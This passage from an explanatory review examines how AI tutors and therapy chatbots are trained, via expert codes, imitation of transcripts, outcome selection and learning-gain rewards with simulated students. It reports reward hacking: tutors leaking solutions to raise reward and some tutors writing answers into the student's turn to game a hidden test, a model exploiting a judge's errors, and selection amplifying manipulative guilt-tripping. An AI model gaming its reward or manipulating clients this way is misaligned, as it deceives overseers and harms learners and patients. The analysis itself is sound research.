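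Unreliable codes also weaken correlations, but not enough to explain the results alone. With a reliability of 0.59, the measured correlation is about 0.77 (the square root of 0.59) times the true one, so correcting for this raises a correlation of 0.07 only to 0.09. During training, as with expert approval, consistent errors are a bigger danger than random ones. PEARL's slight lead over GPT-5.1 when scored by PEARL's own judge suggests that a model learns to exploit consistent errors.

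These techniques may also not matter much, as Webb and colleagues acknowledge. Clients may improve because somebody takes their problem seriously and expects them to get better, and many methods provide that. If so, training on the CTRS would produce a chatbot that looks more like a CBT therapist but helps about as much as before.

### Tutoring moves and learning

Evidence on tutors is thinner and partly contradictory. In *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025) compared tutors' coded moves with student success in two collections of math dialogs. In the first, where tutors helped simulated students, *telling* the student something was associated with less success and asking *probing* questions with more. In the second, taken from a forum where real students asked for help, giving explanations, giving instructions and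 confirming that a student was right were all associated with more success.

Teachers who believe in questioning would expect the first result, and those who believe in clear explanation would expect the second, but success meant different things in the two collections. On the forum, it meant that the replies had resolved the student's question, which an explanation can do without the student learning much. Tutors also adjust to students, as therapists do to clients. They probably do the most telling when a student is already stuck, so telling would be correlated with failure even if it helped.

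The codes are hard to apply reliably. Human annotators of the first collection had trouble separating *probing* from *focus*, a move that directs the student's attention to part of the problem. The best language model that Ikram and colleagues tested correctly labeled only about 60 percent of the tutors' moves in that collection. If a developer rewarded probing but not focus, much of the reward would depend on how the judge interpreted ambiguous questions.

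Experiments that change what tutors do are more informative. In the first study in *Learning from Human Tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001), tutors taught eighth-graders about the circulatory system however they liked, and they explained a lot. In the second, tutors had to hold back explanations and feedback and prompt the students instead. The students learned just as much. This suggests that tutors can do without most of their explanations, but not that explaining does harm.

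In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly gave some human tutors an AI assistant that suggested what to say next. Those tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The assistant may have helped in other ways, such as by catching tutors' mistakes, and students were tested at the end of the lesson rather than later. Even so, the result supports rewarding guiding questions more strongly than any of the correlations do.

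PEARL's rubric fits this evidence fairly well because it allows the tutor to explain directly once a student has made a reasonable number of attempts, stays stuck, or asks for an explanation. But the gains in PEARL's scores came from dialogs with simulated students, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether a better score means that real students learn more in the long run.

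## Copying expert practitioners

A model trained on expert codes learns whatever raises its score, which may not be what helps people. A developer can avoid scores through *imitation*, which means collecting conversations led by good tutors or therapists and training a model to say what they said. If expert therapists help people face their fears, a faithful copy should help too, and the developer doesn't have to define help or measure it.

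### Matching the expert's next word

Developers usually do this by *supervised fine-tuning*, which continues the kind of training that first taught the model to write. The model receives a transcript up to some point in an expert's reply and gives a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model to give more probability to the word the expert used. The quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

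−Σ log p(wₜ | everything before wₜ)

where the sum runs over the words of the expert's replies. If the model gave the expert's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.11.

This formula doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to the model. The transcript contains a client's answers, but she had already given them to her therapist, so the model's guesses can't change them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls such training consequence-blind. No one rates the model's output, and flattering the client lowers the loss only where the expert flattered her.

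Imitation also avoids the problem in Ngo's bestseller example, where the propaganda may persuade the overseer who scores the book's paragraphs. The expert being imitated writes her own paragraph as training text and never has to judge the model's. Hubinger and a coauthor, in *Open Problems in Myopia* (2021), add that an imitator concerned only with the current step would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. For example, a tutor's replies are probably easier to predict when the problems are easy, but such a model would not set easy problems for that reason. Hubinger and his coauthor also suggest that an approval-seeking model might behave much like an imitator but be less safe.

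A model that imitates an expert can still serve long-term aims, because the expert had them. The LessWrong post points out that predicting the next move in a chess game involves working out how the opponent will respond several moves later. Predicting a tutor's next question may likewise require some idea of where she is taking the student. When a tutor sets an exercise without hints because she is thinking about next week, the model learns to set one at that point because tutors do. If the transcripts cover enough of the course to show tutors gradually withdrawing support, imitation could therefore teach a model to do the same, which Macina and colleagues' end-of-dialog reward failed to do.

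It is less clear how well models learn to plan this way. *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction* (Raghunathan, 2026) describes small algorithmic tasks that require planning far ahead. Models trained to predict one word-fragment at a time failed to plan on them, while models trained to predict several at once did well. The tasks don't resemble tutoring much, but the results are a reason to check whether a model trained to copy tutors is following a plan or only sounds as if it is.

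### A tutor trained on real sessions

*TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) uses tutoring data from Polygence, a company that two of the three researchers run. Its tutors guide students one-on-one through projects such as building a wind tunnel or writing a paper, usually over four to six months. The company first tried to build an AI tutor by writing instructions for GPT-4, but new situations kept requiring more instructions. Perczel and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on cleaned transcripts from the company's archive of more than 100,000 hours of tutoring.

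To test the tutors, they fine-tuned another model on the students' side of the transcripts and had it play ten particular students. Each test used about 100 simulated conversations. The table compares Polygence's human tutors with commercial models from 2025 that had no such training.

| Measure | Human tutors | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | about 30% | 5–15% |
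| Words per tutor message | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per message that asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Messages before the tutor wraps up | 150–160 | 30–80 |

Fine-tuning moved both models toward the human figures on every measure. It doubled the students' share of the talk and made conversations 50 percent longer. Training the models to ask about a student's background took much longer, and they still missed a lot of it.

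These measures describe how tutors talk, and Perczel and colleagues concede that a model could do well on them by following a few written rules. The researchers did not measure what anyone learned. Only staff members pretending to be students tried the trained tutor, though the researchers themselves write that even testers who know the subject imitate students poorly.

### Therabot

A team at Dartmouth College has tested Therabot, a chatbot that imitates therapists, on people who needed treatment. According to The Daily Beast's *The Strange Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot*, an early version trained on self-help forums said, "I want my life to be over." In the podcast *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, Nicholas Jacobson, one of the psychologists who built Therabot, recalls that another early version answered "mm hmm" when the team tested it by saying they felt depressed. Within about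 five turns, it often traced their problems to their parents.

Both versions were copying accurately. People on forums do express despair, and therapists do murmur "yeah" and "uh-huh", which reassures a client who can see them nodding. Perczel and colleagues deleted these words from their transcripts where they interrupted the flow.

According to Dartmouth's *Vitals* magazine, Jacobson decided that the quality of the training text mattered far more than the quantity, and organized a team to write it. Experts used the principles of cognitive behavioral therapy to write the dialogues between therapists and patients that Therabot learned from. Therabot therefore copies how experts think therapy should go, which may differ from what they do with a real client on a bad day. Using invented dialogues gets rid of the murmuring, but it also means the training text contains no record of a real patient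 recovering.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half were randomly assigned to use Therabot, and the rest were put on a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks, then kept access without prompts for another four. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group at four and eight weeks, for all three conditions. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent for depression and 31 percent for anxiety, measured from their own starting point rather than against the waiting list. Users sent an average of 260 messages and rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients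 usually rate their bond with outpatient therapists.

The trial is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from copying experts. It compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* also lists the team's other explanations, unrestricted access and natural, open-ended conversation, alongside the use of established therapies. Staff monitored Therabot too, intervening 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and correcting 13 inappropriate replies, including medical advice. If about 100 users sent 260 messages each, that is roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. The rate is low, but without staff those replies would have gone uncorrected.

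### What a transcript leaves out

Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience who isn't involved in Therabot, told Valley News (2026) that a chatbot responds only to the language a person puts in. He has learned to read how people act and show emotion, and he works out who a patient is before deciding what to do, but little of this appears in a transcript.

Suppose a therapist treating fear of dogs decides whether to suggest a video of a barking dog by how each client looks. She suggests it to the 60 percent who look steady and waits with the 40 percent who look close to panic. If they have all just said "I guess I'm ready," a model trained on the transcripts learns to suggest the video 60 percent of the time. It will suggest it to 60 percent of the clients who are close to panic and hold back from 40 percent of the steady ones. The model matches her overall rate but makes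 the wrong choice for 48 percent of clients. More transcripts won't help, because they don't record how the clients looked.

Tutor CoPilot avoids part of this problem. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues drew on experienced teachers' accounts of how they respond to a student's mistake, including what they think the error is, which strategy they choose and why. A language model uses this reasoning to suggest replies to human tutors, who decide whether each one suits the student and can edit or ignore it. In the trial, students of lower-rated tutors became 9 percentage points more likely to master a topic, more than twice the average gain. We would expect roughly this result if Tutor CoPilot passes on expert habits, since good tutors already have them.

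Experts also help by not replying, which a model can't learn from their replies alone. Candido is available to patients for emergencies but not for questions between sessions, because he thinks constant access can make them dependent. A chatbot trained on his sessions would learn to talk like him but would still be available at any hour. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, told Valley News that some participants had bonded with the chatbot and seemed disappointed when the trial ended.

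### When imitation makes a model worse

Fine-tuning can damage skills the model already had. Tahir (2025), in *The Thinking Therapist*, trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), which tries to change how people relate to painful thoughts rather than remove the thoughts. Mistral-Large, another language model, wrote 100 sessions to train on, each 25 turns long, playing both therapist and patient. Tahir rated the sessions for fidelity to ACT and for empathy and kept the best 50, which gave 1,250 examples.

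Tahir trained some versions by plain imitation and others by *ORPO*. ORPO also copies a preferred reply, but it makes that reply more likely relative to a rejected reply to the same message, so the model also learns what to avoid. Neither method accounts for how a patient reacts. Tahir also tried versions that wrote out their reasoning, hidden from the patient, before each reply.

Each version then held 150 sessions with simulated patients, and a copy of Mistral-Large fine-tuned on human ratings scored them.

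| Training | ACT fidelity | ACT fidelity, reasoning first | Empathy | Empathy, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Imitation | 22.1 | 24.8 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| ORPO | 29.5 | 29.6 | 5.8 | 5.7 |

Imitation made the model worse at ACT and less empathetic, even though Tahir had chosen the transcripts partly for empathy. Tahir's explanation is that the model learned the content of the examples from plain imitation and their manner from ORPO, and manner matters more in ACT. With so few examples, the imitation-trained models probably learned surface details. Writing out the reasoning raised their fidelity scores by 2.7 points but made no reliable difference to the other models, so part of what imitation failed to teach may have been the reasons behind the replies.

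Small mistakes may also have accumulated. During training, the model always continues a conversation that the original therapist conducted, but in use it continues its own. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) gives the usual calculation, in which a 1 percent chance of error at each word fragment makes the chance of at least one error in 200 fragments over 86 percent. After an odd remark, the model is in a conversation that the original therapist never had, and it has no example of how to recover. Fidelity scores varied more after imitation than before (standard deviation 8.0 versus 5.8), which would be consistent with a model that sometimes went badly wrong.

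A language model wrote every example, so the result doesn't show that copying human experts fails. Tahir doesn't say where the rejected replies came from, so it's hard to tell what the ORPO versions learned to avoid. A larger model with more varied examples might do better, and Tahir expects more varied data to help imitation more than it helps ORPO. But a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot on therapy transcripts should check that it can still do what it could before, including respond to a crisis.

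### Experts who differ, err or manipulate

A developer who copies experts must choose which ones to copy. Google's LearnLM team, as Perczel and colleagues recount, found it "prohibitively difficult" to define ideal tutoring and now trains its model to follow instructions from each teacher or developer. The team also cited the cost of keeping a fine-tuned tutor up to date while the underlying models improve quickly. A model trained on many tutors may lecture in one message and ask questions in the next, since its training data contains both styles. Labeling the data may partly solve this. In TeachLM, each transcript used to train the simulated students carried a project number, and including that number later made the model play that particular student. A developer could label tutors in the same way and then ask for one tutor's style.

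Experts also make mistakes. Polygence's tutors nearly always check whether a student can code before starting a coding project, but about 20 percent of these projects still run into trouble over their scope or the student's skills. A model that copied the tutors perfectly would have the same trouble about as often, because the training loss is lowest when the model gives each reply as often as they do. If tutors make different mistakes, a model that always gives their most common reply can avoid many of them and do somewhat better than the average tutor. But it can't find an approach to fractions that none of them uses. Under MONA, a teacher can reward a question she would never have thought of, whereas imitation training would penalize it.

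A more serious problem is that some experts manipulate people. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not wipe out humanity, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity and a model that did would be a very poor imitation of one. This reasoning is much less reassuring for a client in therapy, since some therapists have exploited their clients' trust and a model that did the same could be imitating them accurately. More generally, according to the LessWrong post, a consequence-blind model trained to predict people who seek power will predict power-seeking actions.

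Training a model to imitate therapists keeps it from manipulating clients more often just because manipulation works. Suppose therapists make clients feel guilty about leaving in 2 percent of the conversations where leaving comes up. A model that copies them well will do the same in about 2 percent of such conversations, even if guilt is very effective at keeping clients. A model trained to keep clients would learn to use guilt whenever it worked. But 2 percent is an average, so if the therapists mostly did this to lonely clients, the imitating model will too, and it may see far more clients than they ever did.

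### Keeping only the transcripts that ended well

A developer with thousands of transcripts of uneven quality will be tempted to keep only those in which the student passed or the client recovered. Training would still be plain imitation, with no reward in the training objective, but the selection would favor whatever led to good results, including manipulation.

Suppose that in 5 percent of a clinic's transcripts, the therapist makes the client feel that reporting a bad week would let the therapist down. Of these manipulative transcripts, 90 percent end with a good score on a symptom questionnaire, compared with 45 percent of the rest. If a developer starts with 1,000 transcripts and keeps only those with good scores, 45 of the 50 manipulative ones and about 428 of the other 950 remain. The manipulative share rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, although the clients in those transcripts may be no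 better off.

The selection multiplies the odds of manipulation by the ratio of the two success rates, here 0.90 / 0.45 = 2. Selecting once from human transcripts therefore has a limited effect. But a developer may then release the model, collect its conversations and train on the successful ones. If the success rates stay the same and the model copies the selected transcripts faithfully, the odds double with each round of selection.

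| Rounds of selection | Share of manipulative conversations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 5 | 63% |

This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a good ending and 0 for a bad one. Every message in a successful conversation gets credit for the ending, so the horizon is as long as the developer waited for the result. From the second round on, the training text also depends on the model's messages to earlier clients. The LessWrong post warns that models are no longer fully consequence-blind once they learn from text that models have generated or influenced.

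Selecting transcripts of treatments that ended well skews the training data even if every therapist is honest. Clients who would have recovered anyway are more likely to have good outcomes, so their transcripts will be overrepresented. The model is then trained on fewer examples of what a good therapist does when a treatment is failing, which is when a client most needs a change of approach.

A developer can also select for outcomes without meaning to. Perczel and colleagues kept only projects in which a student stayed with the same tutor throughout. This gave them continuous records, but if some students leave tutors who push them, it may also have removed examples of tutors pushing students. Tahir's selection was less prone to this because it was based on ratings of the therapist's technique and empathy rather than the patient's recovery. But a reviewer who has read a whole session knows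 how it ended, and may rate the technique higher when the patient leaves happy.

Perczel and colleagues describe imitation as only the first step in training their tutor. They plan to continue with RLHF and to collect feedback from students on the platform, which could bring students' reactions back into the training.

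## Rewarding learning gains in AI tutors

Ratings, expert scores and transcripts don't measure whether a tutor's students learned anything. Developers could instead reward the tutor for what students can later do without it. In the earlier invented example, a test taken without the tutor would show that the student had come to rely on it, which the end-of-term rating did not. Developers also wouldn't have to take a side between teachers who prefer asking questions and those who prefer clear explanations. If explaining fractions works for one pupil and questioning works for another, training could reward both.

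The usual measure is the *learning gain*, the improvement from a test before tutoring to a test after it, both taken without help. The main obstacle is the number of tests that training needs. A typical training run by Macina and colleagues used about 25,600 tutoring dialogs, and after each one the student attempted a test problem 16 times. The training also compared 16 dialogs on the same problem with the same student, all starting from the same point. A child couldn't do this, because she would know more after the first lesson. Developers therefore use a language model as the student. They have tried several rewards, which differ in how far ahead they measure success and in how they define it.

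### The student's next answer

The shortest horizon is a single reply from the student. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible tutor messages for each point in a set of math dialogs. Human tutors had written some of them and language models the rest. A separate model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each message. GPT-4o also rated each message from 1 to 10 on a teaching rubric, which covered accuracy, useful hints, encouragement and not giving away the final answer. The score for a message was

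s = λy + (1 − λ)r

where *y* is the predicted chance of a correct answer, *r* is the rubric rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the balance between them, normally 0.5. When two messages differed by more than 0.1, the researchers trained a small model to make the better one more likely relative to the other.

In one dialog, a student is calculating the profit Chloe makes by buying strawberries at $50 a dozen and selling them at $30 a half dozen, but forgets to subtract what she paid. GPT-4o told the student that she makes $5 on each half dozen and asked for the total profit. The trained tutor asked what half of $50 is. Both replies got 10 on the rubric, but the predicted chance that the student would answer correctly was 0.59 after GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 after the trained tutor's. With λ at 0.5, the combined scores are about 0.80 and 0.92.

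Much of that advantage comes from asking an easier question. A student who can halve 50 may still not see why the cost of half a dozen matters. Scarlatos and colleagues say the trained tutor's questions usually require more than simple arithmetic like this, and they included the rubric partly to discourage oversimplified messages. But the reward doesn't cover anything after the student's next answer, so it can't show whether the student would have thought of that step alone.

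The trained tutor's messages had an average predicted success of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its rubric rating was almost the same as GPT-4o's. The predictions are about simulated students, played by GPT-3.5 in the original dialogs, and Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation. Two university students also ranked the replies at 50 points in the dialogs by how likely each was to get a correct answer. On average they favored the trained tutor, but their rankings barely agreed with each other (0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) or with the prediction model (0.08). People may be unable to tell which of two reasonable messages will get a correct answer.

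### Solving the tutored problem

Nam and colleagues extended the horizon to a whole dialog by rewarding the tutor if the simulated student solved the problem within 20 turns. At each turn, a language model answers a list of questions about the conversation, such as whether the student has asked something or sounds positive. A small policy uses these answers, encoded as 25 numbers, to choose one of four actions: instruct, encourage, ask a question, or bring a distracted student back to the problem. A language model then writes a message to carry out that action.

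With so few actions, the researchers could estimate from 3,000 generated dialogs how often each action eventually led to a solution. A question could therefore get credit for a solution several turns later, unlike under Scarlatos and colleagues' reward. The researchers then generated 2,500 more dialogs to try actions that looked better than the original tutor's. In 300 simulated test dialogs, the resulting tutor got the student to a solution more often than a language model given only written instructions. However, all the training dialogs were about one problem about average speed, and on seven new problems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

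The reward also doesn't distinguish between a student who worked out the answer and one who repeated it. A tutor that explains the whole solution gets the same +1 as one that asks good questions, or slightly more if the explanation takes fewer turns.

TutorRL, which David Dinucu-Jianu and others built in 2025, tests the student after the dialog. Macina and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TutorRL, explain that the student tries the same problem again with the whole conversation still visible. The tutor can therefore raise its reward most easily by stating the answer, so TutorRL subtracts a penalty when a judge model finds that the tutor has leaked the answer. According to Adak and colleagues, pushing harder for solved problems leads to more leaked answers, while stricter teaching leads to fewer solved problems.

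Such a penalty is difficult to set correctly because the right size varies with the problem. Suppose that on an easy problem, guiding questions lead the student to a solution 70 percent of the time, and telling the answer always does. A penalty just above 0.3 then makes questions the better choice. On a hard problem where questions work only 20 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.8. A developer who sets it that high for every problem may get a tutor that avoids any hint a judge could mistake for an answer.

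When Macina and colleagues tested TutorRL on 494 problems, it still gave away the solution in 83 percent of dialogs, compared with 93 percent for the model it started from. Students tutored by either model did about equally well on a new problem. The test used a student that TutorRL had not trained with, so it may understate the method's effect in its original setting.

### EDUARDO: a new problem with the tutor's words hidden

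Macina and colleagues used EDUARDO, a method published in October 2026, in the experiment described earlier, which rewarded the tutor for the student's improvement on a new problem of the same kind. They tried to design the test so that telling the student the solution would no longer help. During the test, the student sees its own messages from the dialog, but "(hidden)" replaces everything the tutor wrote.

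In one tutored problem, *m* is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student must find m² − 2m + 1. The student has to notice that m² − 2m equals 7, which makes the answer 8. In the test problem, *r* is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student must find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. Knowing that the first answer was 8 doesn't help. If the tutor pointed out the trick, the student can no longer read that message, but can still use their own earlier explanation if they wrote one, such as "m² − 2m is 7, so I can put 7 in."

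The student attempts the test problem 16 times before the dialog and 16 times after it. If *pre* and *post* are the shares of correct attempts, the gain is

(post − pre) / (1 − pre)

Suppose a student gets 4 of 16 questions right before the dialog and 10 of 16 after it, so the share of correct answers rises from 0.25 to 0.625. The gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, or half the gap to a perfect score. A rise from 0.75 to 0.875 also counts as 0.5, so the tutor can get the same reward with a student who was already doing well. If the student gets worse, the gain is the difference between the two shares, so a fall from 0.25 to 0.125 counts as −0.125.

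The tutor receives this gain as its reward only if the dialog passes two checks, which Macina and colleagues call gates. A judge model checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that no student mistake went unaddressed, then checks that the tutor didn't give away the solution. A dialog that fails either check gets −0.2, however much the student improved. Questions that do the work for the student, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?" before the student has tried anything, also count as giving away the solution. The correctness check also rejects dialogs in which the tutor dictates words for the student to repeat. Some tutors learned to do this during development, putting their answers into the student's messages, which the test didn't hide.

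The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using a small model with 4 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows how often an automatic scoring model rated the tutor's reply above the one a human teacher had given at the same point in a different set of dialogs.

| Training | Simulated gain | Dialogs with solution handed over | Reply preferred to human teacher's |
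|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution in 61 percent of dialogs, yet its students gained almost as much. The 0.02 difference is well within the margin of error. (The version that left the tutor's words visible had a similar gain, but technical problems cut off so many of its dialogs that its other results are hard to interpret.) Hiding the tutor's words kept telling from raising the reward but added no penalty for it, so the reward did not discourage the habit of telling that the model had from its earlier training.

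Macina and colleagues found that the student model's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. This is probably because the model's parameters stay fixed, so it learns only in the sense that earlier text in the conversation affects its later answers. It can use a copied solution as well as one it worked out, whereas a child remembers an answer better after working it out.

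The choice between telling and teaching came from a rule the researchers wrote, based on education research, and not from the measured gain. Developers who reward learning gains therefore still have to take a side in the old dispute among teachers, at least with a student like this one. The rule seems easier to set than TutorRL's penalty. Because telling no longer raises the gain, the researchers could use the same value, −0.2, for all their models, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

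The rule doesn't fully work, since the small tutor still gave away the solution in 31 percent of dialogs. The largest tutor did so in only 9 percent, but the rate was the same for the model it started from. The table also compares just one training run of each version.

### More questions, less independence

Training changed the largest tutor's style. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of its moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 percent. Explanations fell from 18.5 to 3.9 percent, and supplied answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 percent.

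The gates explain why the tutor gives fewer explanations and answers, but not why it asks for more justifications, since it could have given hints or analogies instead. The hidden test is probably the reason. Only the student's own words carry over to the test, so the tutor does best when it gets the student to write down reasoning that also applies to the next problem. In the example above, asking "Why can you use 7 there?" may produce the sentence that the student needs later. Teachers ask for explanations for a similar reason, although a child has to remember the explanation rather than reread it.

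The tutor also stopped setting independent work, because the benefit comes after the dialog. Suppose that letting the student struggle through an exercise alone lowers the gain on today's test problem by 0.05 but raises it by 0.05 on each of the next four. The net gain over all five problems is 0.15. EDUARDO's reward covers only today's problem, so the exercise lowers the reward by 0.05, and training teaches the tutor to stop setting it.

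A developer could try to fix this by making each training episode a sequence of problems, with less help each time and a test at the end. But the same frozen student would be a poor guide to how quickly to withdraw help. It doesn't forget unless old messages drop out of its context, and it never gains confidence from solving problems alone, so the longer episodes would still miss the benefits they are meant to capture.

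Encouragement was also rare, at 1.7 percent of moves before training and 2.0 percent after. The simulated student doesn't get discouraged or quit, so praising its effort doesn't increase the reward. A real pupil may well get discouraged and quit if her tutor keeps asking her to justify herself without ever saying "good thinking". Macina and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding other goals to the reward.

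They also compared the largest tutor with commercial models in simulated dialogs based on real tutoring sessions, with a different model playing the student. Given only ordinary instructions, EDUARDO scored 0.96 out of 1 for supporting the student without taking over and 0.44 for pushing the student to reason rigorously. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.83 and 0.48. When the researchers gave both models the judge's criteria, Opus 4.8 rose to 0.98 and 0.92, and EDUARDO to 0.98 and 0.67. In this test, a strong model with a good description of teaching did better than a smaller one trained on learning gains. However, the smaller tutor used far less computation on hidden reasoning, which matters when a pupil is waiting for an answer.

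### How realistic are simulated students?

All these rewards depend on how well a language model simulates a learner. A common approach is to tell a capable model to act like a confused twelve-year-old. Macina and colleagues avoided this because such simulated students act out mistakes and then learn unnaturally well. Instead, they used a fairly weak model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on problems it often gets wrong. Its errors are real, but it doesn't have a child's limited working memory or the misconceptions that children typically pass through. A tutor trained with only this simulated student may also learn to fix weaknesses particular to that model.

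Another approach is to train the simulated student on records of real learners. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 60 people playing chess, writing in English as a second language, or doing math. One person's records are too few to train a model, so they first trained on many students' records together to capture common mistakes. They then continued training on each person's records to produce 60 separate simulators.

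The table compares StudentSim with GPT-5.4, which was instructed to play the same people. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely each simulator matches what the person actually did and how often it reaches the right answer after reading a tutor's guidance.

| Subject | Match with the person, GPT-5.4 | Match with the person, StudentSim | Right after guidance, GPT-5.4 | Right after guidance, StudentSim |
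|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The improvement in chess is large. In one position where three players made three different moves, the three simulators predicted all three. In math, the simulator picked the same option as the student, out of four, 64 percent of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did.

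The scores for responding to guidance are harder to interpret, because higher isn't necessarily more realistic. They measure how often the simulator reached the correct answer, not how often the real student would have. In chess and math, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so there is no record of the person reacting to it. A simulator that corrected itself after every piece of guidance, however bad, would score a perfect 1. Yang and colleagues reasonably point out that a simulated student who ignores guidance can't help train a tutor. But if the simulated student corrects 92 percent of its mistakes after one explanation, the tutor gets little practice with students who still don't understand.

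Yang and colleagues also used the version of StudentSim trained on many players together to train a chess tutor. The tutor comments on a player's bad move, the simulated player chooses again, and a chess engine measures the improvement. Eight competitive players rated advice from this tutor and two others without knowing which tutor had produced it. They gave it 3.31 out of 5 for guidance, compared with 3.08 for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student and 2.99 for one without this training. They found no misleading factual error in 90.5 percent of its comments, compared with 71.6 and 75.7 percent for the other two.

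These results don't isolate the benefit of a more realistic student. StudentSim's reward also penalized the tutor for misdescribing the board and scored its teaching style. The GPT-5.4 reward did neither, so the penalty may explain much of the difference in accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that these additions count as an advantage of the simulator because computing them requires access to the model's internal workings, which OpenAI doesn't expose for GPT-5.4. That may be a good reason to use StudentSim, but it doesn't show how much the realism contributed. Raters judged the advice, but nobody measured whether chess players improved by following it.

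StudentSim covers one problem and one correction at a time. Yang and colleagues leave it to later work to model how students acquire, retain and forget knowledge over many sessions. Rewarding a tutor for withdrawing support at the right time would require a simulated student that does all three.

### Evidence from real students

Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching in some way, but only 10 measured what human students learned, and only one checked whether that learning lasted or transferred. In 20 studies, the system estimated what the student knew, and in 14 of those the estimate affected what the system did next. Only nine studies combined such an estimate with an action based on it, an explicit teaching strategy and a later result. Developers therefore have little published evidence about which of these steps improve learning.

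The best evidence on adaptive tutoring comes from the trial mentioned earlier, in which tailoring practice problems to each student raised exam scores. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course in the first half of 2025. All had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which had instructions not to give direct answers. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of problems, from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Both groups took the final exam in person, without devices.

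The algorithm was rewarded for matching the difficulty of each problem to the student's estimated skill, not for raising exam scores. After each problem, a language model counted the student's serious attempts, ignoring changes such as a corrected typo. From these counts, the system estimated how many attempts the student would currently need for a standard problem, and how many she would still need once she stopped improving.

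Suppose a student needs five attempts at the start of a topic and should eventually need two. Once the estimate of how many she needs has fallen to three, one of the three extra attempts remains, or 0.33 of the distance. The researchers set the right difficulty at "easy" while more than 0.6 of the distance remains, "medium" down to 0.4, "hard" down to 0.2 and "very hard" below that. This student should therefore get a hard problem. The algorithm gets a reward of 1 for choosing one and loses 0.25 for each level it is off. To choose a problem, it simulates the next ten and adds up their rewards without discounting.

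Chung and colleagues considered rewarding mastery itself but thought that this would neglect whether students stayed engaged. Their model of learning suggests another reason not to reward mastery. In the model, harder problems always make a student improve faster, so a reward for simulated mastery would have given everyone the hardest problems from the first day. In a pilot analysis of 28 students, harder problems seemed to help those who already knew some Python but not beginners. The researchers instead relied on an old idea in education, that students learn best from work slightly beyond what they can already do, and used pilot data to set the thresholds by hand. Their reward is therefore closer to an expert's judgment about good teaching than to a measured result, and the exam then tested that judgment.

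The estimated benefit of 0.15 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The plausible range is roughly 0.02 to 0.28, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. Chung and colleagues equate the 0.15 estimate to six to nine months of schooling by some estimates, but this conversion depends on how much students in other countries and subjects usually learn in a year. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already had some Python skill gained almost nothing.

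Both groups completed about the same number of problems, so students with the adaptive sequence spent more time and attempts on each one. This extra effort seems to explain the benefit, but the researchers didn't assign it at random, so something else, such as motivation, might have raised both effort and exam scores. Students with the adaptive sequence also asked the chatbot for explanations more often and for answers less often, according to ratings by a language model. This suggests that students sometimes misuse chatbots because they have been given problems that are too hard or too dull.

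The result is encouraging for tutors that plan ahead, but it provides little evidence about how to train a tutor's conversation, because the researchers did not train the chatbot. They randomly varied the teaching approach in its instructions and found no meaningful difference in exam scores. They analyzed only 770 of the 1,047 students who started. They had set most of the reasons for exclusion in advance, such as dropping out or cheating, and the number of students lost didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

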